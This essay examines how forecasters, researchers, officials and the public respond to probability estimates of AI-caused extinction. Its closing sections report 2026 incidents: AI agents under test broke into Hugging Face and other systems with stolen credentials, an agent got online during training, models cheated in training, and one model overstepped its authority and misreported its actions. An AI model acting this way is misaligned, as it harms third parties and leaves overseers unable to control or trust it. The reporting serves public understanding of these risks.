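The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across the four outcomes, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

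Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now lean towards the experts. All four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If she treats them as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the results as if they were independent gives about 65 to 1, which is far too strong.

The tournament gives little support for extending this credit to the experts' views on extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate (the experts were further off on green hydrogen and carbon capture), and participants with better short-run scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century. Faster progress should make them doubt their 2450 forecast, but it isn't evidence against their belief that killing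 everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI.

More of the questions will be resolved in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### An hour at Harvard

People who join forecasting tournaments have usually thought about the subject before. Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a more mixed audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the claim that language models might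 understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of people didn't change their answer. How people's answers changed depended strongly on how much they said they had heard about the topic before.

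| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) People's earlier beliefs mattered less than their familiarity with the arguments. Their estimates before the event did not significantly predict who would move, and the familiarity groups had arrived with similar estimates. The effect of familiarity fits Bayes' rule quite well, since someone who has already heard an argument has presumably counted it and needn't count it again. But stubborn experts would produce the same pattern. Also, the "20%" who moved down are two people.

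The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and its median estimate beforehand was already 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group that answered both surveys without hearing the talk, and it did not survey attendees again a month later. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and nobody knows whether they skipped the second because the talk failed to convince them or for an unrelated reason. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had a stake in the result.

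The study is fair evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. It is weaker evidence of how people react to reading "10%" in a headline without any argument.

### Do people who know more worry more?

Familiarity went with smaller changes at Harvard, but among AI researchers it seems to go with more concern. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 people with professional or graduate experience in machine learning rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

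People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation of −0.23). Another idea was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case explaining it should raise concern. But people who already worry about AI could also be more likely than sceptics to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship devoted to the subject, so they would know the vocabulary and be worried whichever explanation is right. The correlation of −0.23 is also modest, with familiarity with the idea accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

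The concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use that to argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, and that argument would be just as good as the one about safety concepts.

The survey also included a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, among them a passage by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the effects were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because five minutes of reading is too little to make anyone familiar with the field, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, which was probably too few to detect anything but a large effect.

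Field's respondents fell into two rough camps, those who see AI as a tool they can control and those who see future AI as an agent they can't. The camps overlapped, though. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. *Nature*'s editorial writers and Stuart Russell might find more common ground in that pair of views than in arguing about an estimate of the risk.

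### How officials revise their beliefs

The best evidence on how policymakers take in new findings comes from international development rather than AI. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants judged how likely a programme such as school meals was to raise enrolment by different amounts. They then saw hypothetical results from further studies, some better and some worse than they had expected, and answered again.

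A Bayesian moves from her old estimate towards the new result by a fraction

k = v₀/(v₀ + v₁),

where v₀ is the variance of her own belief, a measure of how unsure she is, and v₁ is the variance of the new result. Say she expects a gain of two percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds four. If the study's variance is also 1, she should go halfway, to 3. If it is a much vaguer study with a variance of 3, she should go a quarter of the way, to 2.5.

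Vivalt and Coville found that people didn't distinguish enough between precise and vague results, and changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. These habits could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, and to be too sure of it, with a range of likely values 31% narrower.

Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, and started out more optimistic and more certain, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their biases. If that holds for AI, an official and a scientist who disagree about an estimate disagree mainly because they started with different beliefs, not because one handles evidence worse. It might not hold, because the policymakers were judging hypothetical results for a kind of programme they had reason to hope would work.

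What counts as good news can also depend on a person's earlier views. *How people update beliefs about climate change* reports that people who strongly believed in man-made warming changed their views far more when told it would be worse than expected, while others responded more to news that it would be milder. If people read AI estimates in the same way, those with different earlier views could end up further apart after seeing one alarming figure and one reassuring figure in the same week. That would be a bias, unlike the growing gap between Ana and Clara, who both responded to the news correctly.

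### Choosing an end of the range

Estimates of AI risk often come as ranges, which makes it easier for readers to interpret them to fit what they already expect. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, neither about AI, in which people saw numerical ranges and judged which values within them were most likely. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people's beliefs about global warming shifted their answers toward the values that suited those beliefs.

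Skill with numbers did not prevent the effect, which remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy and general reasoning ability. The effect shrank when they made the correct interpretation clear. According to the European food-safety authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, they did this with a graph, which in one instance removed the effect.

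Estimates of AI risk leave readers a lot of room for interpretation. In AI Impacts' latest survey, a quarter of researchers gave estimates of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. A reader who hears "between 1% and 25%" and assumes that the low values are the most likely, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at the top, would get an average of 9%. A reader who assumes the reverse would get 17%. Both readings fit the range they heard. A graph could show them how the answers were distributed, but not which researchers were right.

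### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing how developers, legislators, investors and the public respond to the same estimate of AI risk, with people in each group randomly assigned to see it or not. Claims about how the four groups differ are therefore mostly inferred from what their members say and do.

In a simple design, participants would give their own probability for a defined event and period, read an estimate, and answer again. A control group, which the Harvard study lacked, would read something unrelated between its two answers. The researchers could work out how much weight each person gave the estimate by dividing their odds after reading it by their odds before. Someone who goes from 1% to 3%, for example, has treated the estimate as roughly three times likelier to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't.

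If investors and legislators gave an estimate the same weight but still reached very different views, their earlier views of the danger would explain the gap. If their earlier views were similar, the more likely cause would be that they trust different sources. Randomly telling some participants that the figure came from an AI company and others that it came from a university would test this directly. The study should also ask what participants would do, because people with similar expectations can want different things. For instance, local officials from both major US parties expected similar risks from AI but differed more over how to regulate it.

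Recruiting participants would be harder. Vivalt and Coville e-mailed past workshop attendees, and about 10% took part. The rate was 31% at the workshops themselves, where interviewers approached officials during coffee breaks.

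## Does the presentation change the estimate and the response?

The way a probability is expressed, such as 10%, 1 in 10 or "unlikely", can affect both the estimate people give when a researcher asks for one and how they react to someone else's estimate. There is striking evidence that it affects the estimates members of the public give. Most AI studies of people's reactions compare kinds of warning, such as extinction and job losses, rather than ways of writing a probability.

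### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams. They answered in percentages, with a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

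The institute then asked the same group a different question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from a lightning strike over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

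Multiplying the AI answers by a world population of eight billion gives 160 million expected deaths from the percentages and about 270 from the odds. An analyst could justify almost any safety measure or almost none, depending on which figure she used.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, and either could be the cause. People mostly see percentages for fairly ordinary events, such as an election win, and "one in a million" for things like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. The examples could have shown people how rare a rare event can be, or suggested what kind of answer the researchers expected. Participants might also have taken the repeated question as a hint that their earlier answer was too high.

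Some evidence suggests that the examples mattered. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger describes a follow-up in which his team removed the lowest probability from the list. Several people then chose the lowest remaining number. They may have had no idea how small a probability they were giving, or may only have meant that the risk was very low.

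Commenters under the institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the two causes. One group would see very rare events and answer in percentages, and another would see common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, and answer in odds. If only the group shown rare events gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause.

### Which answer is better?

The percentages may well be too high. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. In that case, the survey itself inflates people's estimates of the risk.

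But the participants' median of 1 in 15 million looks far too low. Over the 78 years to 2100, it works out to about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies an average extinction risk of about one in a million a year. The median would put humanity's risk more than a thousand times lower, despite nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so the risk could be that low, but few participants can have meant to claim that it is.

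Comparisons can bring an estimate closer to a known figure. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the correct figure was around 1 in 50,000. So a list of rare events doesn't always lower people's estimates. But nobody can look up the probability of extinction, so a large change in people's estimates of it doesn't show that they have become more accurate.

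Morris describes plans to test forecasters on simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. The result could matter for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that governments should treat 0.000001% as 0.001% if forecasters can't distinguish the two. A commenter replied that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If he is right, that rule would add caution to estimates that are already too high.

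### Experts and the wording of a question

By September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect much smaller than the 600,000-fold drop among the public could still be large. If the odds question lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, their 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

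AI researchers' estimates change with the wording of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) sometimes asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and sometimes for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, so someone who gives 2060 as the year for a 50% chance should answer 50% when asked about 2060. Yet the researchers' answers differed between the forms on every question about the future, and the survey team averaged them. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show which form comes closer to what the researchers believe.

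In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a change of wording moved one forecast by almost seventy years. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the dates should have been much closer.

The same survey had three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, given to different researchers. The median estimate was 5% for the version with "future AI advances" as the cause, and also 5% for the version that added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% for the version with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.

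Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the estimate for it should have been no higher than the estimate for a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Naming the mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman similarly found that people judged a deadly flood caused by an earthquake more likely than a deadly flood from any cause.

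Still, the median's rise from 5% to 10% may make the effect of the wording look bigger than it was. So many researchers choose round numbers that a small shift in their answers can double the median.

### Does the question presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He said almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

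This warning is fair for the conditional answers, because a headline that left out the assumption would overstate the fears of a researcher who doubts that anyone will build such machines. But the general extinction question did not assume that the machines would be built, so a respondent who thought them impossible could have answered zero.

Dietterich's broader complaint was that the survey focused on how much to worry. This applies less to the conditional question, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The question gave good outcomes as much space as bad ones, and the median for the extremely bad outcome was still 5%. Offering five boxes may tempt people to put something in each, which would be a different bias. The conditional question assumes the technology exists and the other mentions only the catastrophe, yet both have a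 median of 5%, so neither flaw alone is likely to explain the result.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This justifies asking the question, but it doesn't show that the wording had no effect. Critics had also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations connected with effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

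Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or the time frame. Adding such details might raise the estimates, since the wording that named a mechanism had the highest median of the three. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. He wanted research that assessed each danger and benefit separately, which is probably a better remedy.

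### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Van Erven also called talk of extinction a smokescreen that draws attention away from urgent present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about risks including existential ones and present harms such as biased systems.

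Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which was much greater to begin with.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make readers worry less about another, at least right after reading. Extinction risk could still crowd out biased hiring software on front pages or in legislative hearings, where space and time are limited, but the study did not cover newspapers or legislatures.

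The experiments also compared themes, so they don't show the effect of stating a probability. A headline that AI "could end humanity" and one that gives a 5% chance of it might have different effects.

### The least compelling warning

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which warnings people find most compelling. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

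The theme of jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mental health would have finished in the middle without one message that lowered its average: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of which messages people happened to see. But each theme had only three messages, and the therapist line shows how much one poor sentence can matter. The paper's summary also slightly overstates the findings when it calls existential risk the worst theme in every demographic group. In the detailed results, it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

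Another limit is that forced choices only rank the messages, so some would have finished last even if all 18 had alarmed people. A low rank therefore can't show that a warning about extinction leaves people unmoved. The results don't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which such warnings raised concern.

The paper is also part of a campaign. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for stronger rules on AI. The foundation's survey of five countries had already identified jobs and children as promising themes, so Trippenbach and colleagues had some reason to hope for the result they got. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously, and many of their allies had built campaigns on it, so the result was unflattering to their own side.

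A more important problem is that the researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but measured which message people called compelling. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme might therefore produce less political action than the test suggests.

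Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Evidence from other subjects supports each explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to warnings about AI.

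In September 2026, people from AI companies talked openly about extinction, and reporters, pollsters and senators took notice. That response is consistent with the paper, which predicts that a bold message will catch the public's attention and that most people will then dismiss it. In the Politico poll that month, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues had put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in earlier polls. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is no obvious jump.

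The September warnings also came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so people had something concrete to picture. The paper gives a similar explanation for the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. The response in September is therefore some evidence that warnings of extinction can hold people's attention when events make them less abstract. It doesn't show that they have overtaken warnings about jobs or children. Somebody would have to repeat the test to find that out.

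### What "very likely" means to a reader

The best evidence on how the wording of a probability affects readers comes from climate science, not AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probability such words conveyed in sentences from the panel's reports.

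People read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. When the sentences gave the numerical range beside the words, people came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished better between the terms.

If this holds for AI, Anthropic's "very low" ratings may alarm readers more than the company intends. A published scale would help, but a developer who can't estimate the probability can't honestly place it on one.

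Experts may also hesitate to show how unsure they are, for fear of losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. The subjects included immigration and global warming but, again, not AI. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements that a figure was uncertain, rather than from numerical ranges.

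This is mildly encouraging for anyone who would rather publish a range than a single P(doom). But the ranges in those experiments were for quantities that statisticians can measure, and readers might well put much less trust in a range as wide as the one AI researchers' estimates span.

### One estimate written five ways

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reviews five forecasting problems, none about AI, and concludes that the wording of a forecast should match the reader's task. An insurer setting one-year premiums needs a yearly rate, while a legislator considering a permanent ban needs the risk over a long period. Raftery also stresses that people trust forecasters whose probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, but nobody can demonstrate such a match for forecasts of extinction.

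The table takes a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, counted from the end of 2026.

| Form | How the estimate reads | Likely effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% by 2100 | Unknown, since no AI study seems to have compared it with the other forms |
| Odds | 1 in 20 by 2100 | Perhaps more alarming than 5%, but this is only a guess |
| Yearly rate | About 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,400 | Probably less alarming, judging by research on seat belts |
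| Words | "Very unlikely" by 2100, on the IPCC's scale | Many readers would probably take it to mean more than 5% |
| Comparison | Five times an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash | Depends on the hazard, with no direct evidence for AI |

The guess about odds comes from a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, who felt that 0.1% sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high. If he is right, people may give lower estimates when they answer in odds, but react more strongly when they read someone else's estimate in odds.

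In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people the risk of dying on a single car journey, about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others the risk over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. Those who saw the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts, though both figures described the same danger. A developer who wanted to reassure people about AI could therefore quote the yearly risk of catastrophe, and a campaigner could quote the total risk to 2100, without either changing the estimate. The yearly figure assumes that the danger is the same every year.

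If people read "very unlikely" as they do in climate reports, they will imagine a probability higher than 5%, even though the phrase sounds reassuring. Writing "very unlikely (5%)" should correct much of the misunderstanding. It might not settle how worried readers should be, because they can accept the 5% and still object to calling it very unlikely when everyone's life is at stake.

The effect of a comparison depends heavily on which hazard the writer chooses. The car-crash figure makes 5% look like a larger version of a risk people already accept, while the aircraft comparison makes it look intolerable. Lightning would make it look enormous, since 5% is 15,000 times the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning. Yet when the institute put lightning on its list and asked people for their own estimates, the median for AI was one-hundredth of the risk from lightning.

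## Do estimates or events change what people do?

By the autumn of 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had publicly put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, but mostly specialists discussed their figures. A year later, a similar figure was in headlines around the world and in speeches to the US Senate. In the meantime, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had paused parts of their training. This makes July to November 2026 a useful but messy test of whether people act on estimates of the risk or on events.

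### From Hugging Face to GPT-6.1 Astra

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

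This led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,000 test runs. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems. Within a week, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident with a Claude model, and Meta reported one with a Meta model.

On 7 August OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training with rewards) for its latest models. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had also paused some work. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra.

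Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic only after all this. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post that week.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have been training offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI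 внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model.

Coxon and Hubinger can't have caused the August pauses, because they posted afterwards. They could have influenced companies' decisions from mid-September on.

### The reasons companies gave

None of the reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic gave for these decisions includes a probability of catastrophe.

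| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month | Models were finding ways to cheat in training | Defects found by monitoring |
| July | OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed | Incidents in internal use |
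| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | It could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Test result |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and the tests of Astra | Incident and test result |
| August | Anthropic pauses hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems | Incident |
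| September | OpenAI halts training and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got online during training | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its authority and misreported what it had done | Test result |
| November | Anthropic postpones its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Neither |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations over a few days and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that Astra might be at the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also cited the Hugging Face breach and rapid progress in its own research. Its July post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), likewise described failures that staff had seen.

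Test results can also give a company a reason to release a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests, modelled on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. The earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI used results like these to justify releasing its first Critical model. But Mint reports that the UK institute, in simulations it ran itself, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, so a company's decision can depend on whose tests it uses.

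OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions and train it to behave better.

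The summer's incidents may have influenced the decision about releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, even though a different model got online on 20 September. The company's agents had just broken into other people's systems, so it would have struggled to defend releasing a model it knew to overstep.

Anthropic had acted before any of the public incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates most of this work to the spring and attributes it to more capable models, growing use of autonomous agents and the strain on its checks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training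 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) makes the staff moves look like a response to the incidents by listing them alongside the August pauses.

A company's stated reason for acting is not always its full reason. A company can act publicly on a security flaw more easily than on a 10% risk estimate, because engineers can fix the flaw and training can resume. Nobody could say what would have to happen for the estimate to fall far enough to resume training. A company may also prefer a reason that makes the problem look manageable. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak.

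### Why the alarm spread in September

The estimate of a more than one-in-ten chance probably doesn't fully explain the public's reaction. Coxon's post, which started the wave, contained no probability, and Hinton's and Amodei's figures were just as easy to repeat but had caused no such panic. The estimate may still have contributed, because it fits in a headline and most of the people who saw it had probably never seen a P(doom) before.

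The effect of Hubinger's number is also hard to separate from the effect of his reputation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that only the speaker's reputation supports it. If she is right, people would have ignored the same 10% from an anonymous account.

The messengers were indeed unusual. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, so he gave up money to leave, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports. That makes it less likely that he was a salesman. Hubinger kept his job, but he contradicted the reassuring things a company would normally want to tell investors weeks before a share sale. (Some people nevertheless took his post for marketing.)

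Coxon didn't reveal any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. His main new evidence was his account that his colleagues were more frightened in private than in the press. Leaving isn't enough to cause alarm, either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in ethics and safety who had recently left OpenAI, and their departures drew far less attention than his.

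The incidents are a third possible cause of the panic. By September, a reader who doubted that software could act against its makers' wishes had seen several examples. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed as details of the Hugging Face breach came out. Coxon referred to the breach and called such events "warning shots", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. But the breach had been public for seven weeks when he posted, so if incidents alone had been enough, the panic should have started in July.

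Rising capability best explains why Anthropic acted in April, before the public incidents, and again in November, when Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It doesn't explain the timing of the public alarm well, because the models didn't suddenly improve in the second week of September.

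The evidence suggests that incidents and test results influenced the companies' decisions more than published estimates did. The most plausible account of the public reaction is that the incidents had prepared people to believe a warning and Coxon's resignation made this one credible. Hubinger's number probably helped the warning spread.

### Why one summer can't separate the causes

This account could easily be wrong, because the four possible causes were not independent. More capable models made the break-ins possible, Coxon used a break-in to support his warning, and Hubinger gave his 10% estimate in reply to Coxon. Isolating the estimate's effect would require a comparison case with the same incidents and the same resignation but no estimate, and none exists.

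Earlier estimates may also have influenced the companies without appearing among their reasons. Suppose two executives would each pause training if they put the risk of catastrophe above 25%. Before the summer, one put it at 15% and the other at 2%. Both think the Hugging Face breach was twice as likely to happen if the danger is real than if it is not. The first executive's estimate rises to 26% and she pauses, while the second's rises to 3.9% and he continues. The first could truthfully give the breach as her reason, although she would not have paused if she had started at 2%.

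OpenAI paused work on Astra in August after a test result reached a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. People who think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to write such rules in advance, so an estimate of the risk may have contributed to the pause by influencing the framework about three years earlier.

Public warnings can also influence officials indirectly. In a report on its models' misbehaviour, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Sam Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

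### Afraid, and still using it

Most people who say they are afraid of AI don't seem to do much about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that a majority in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought AI likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in what the organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety.

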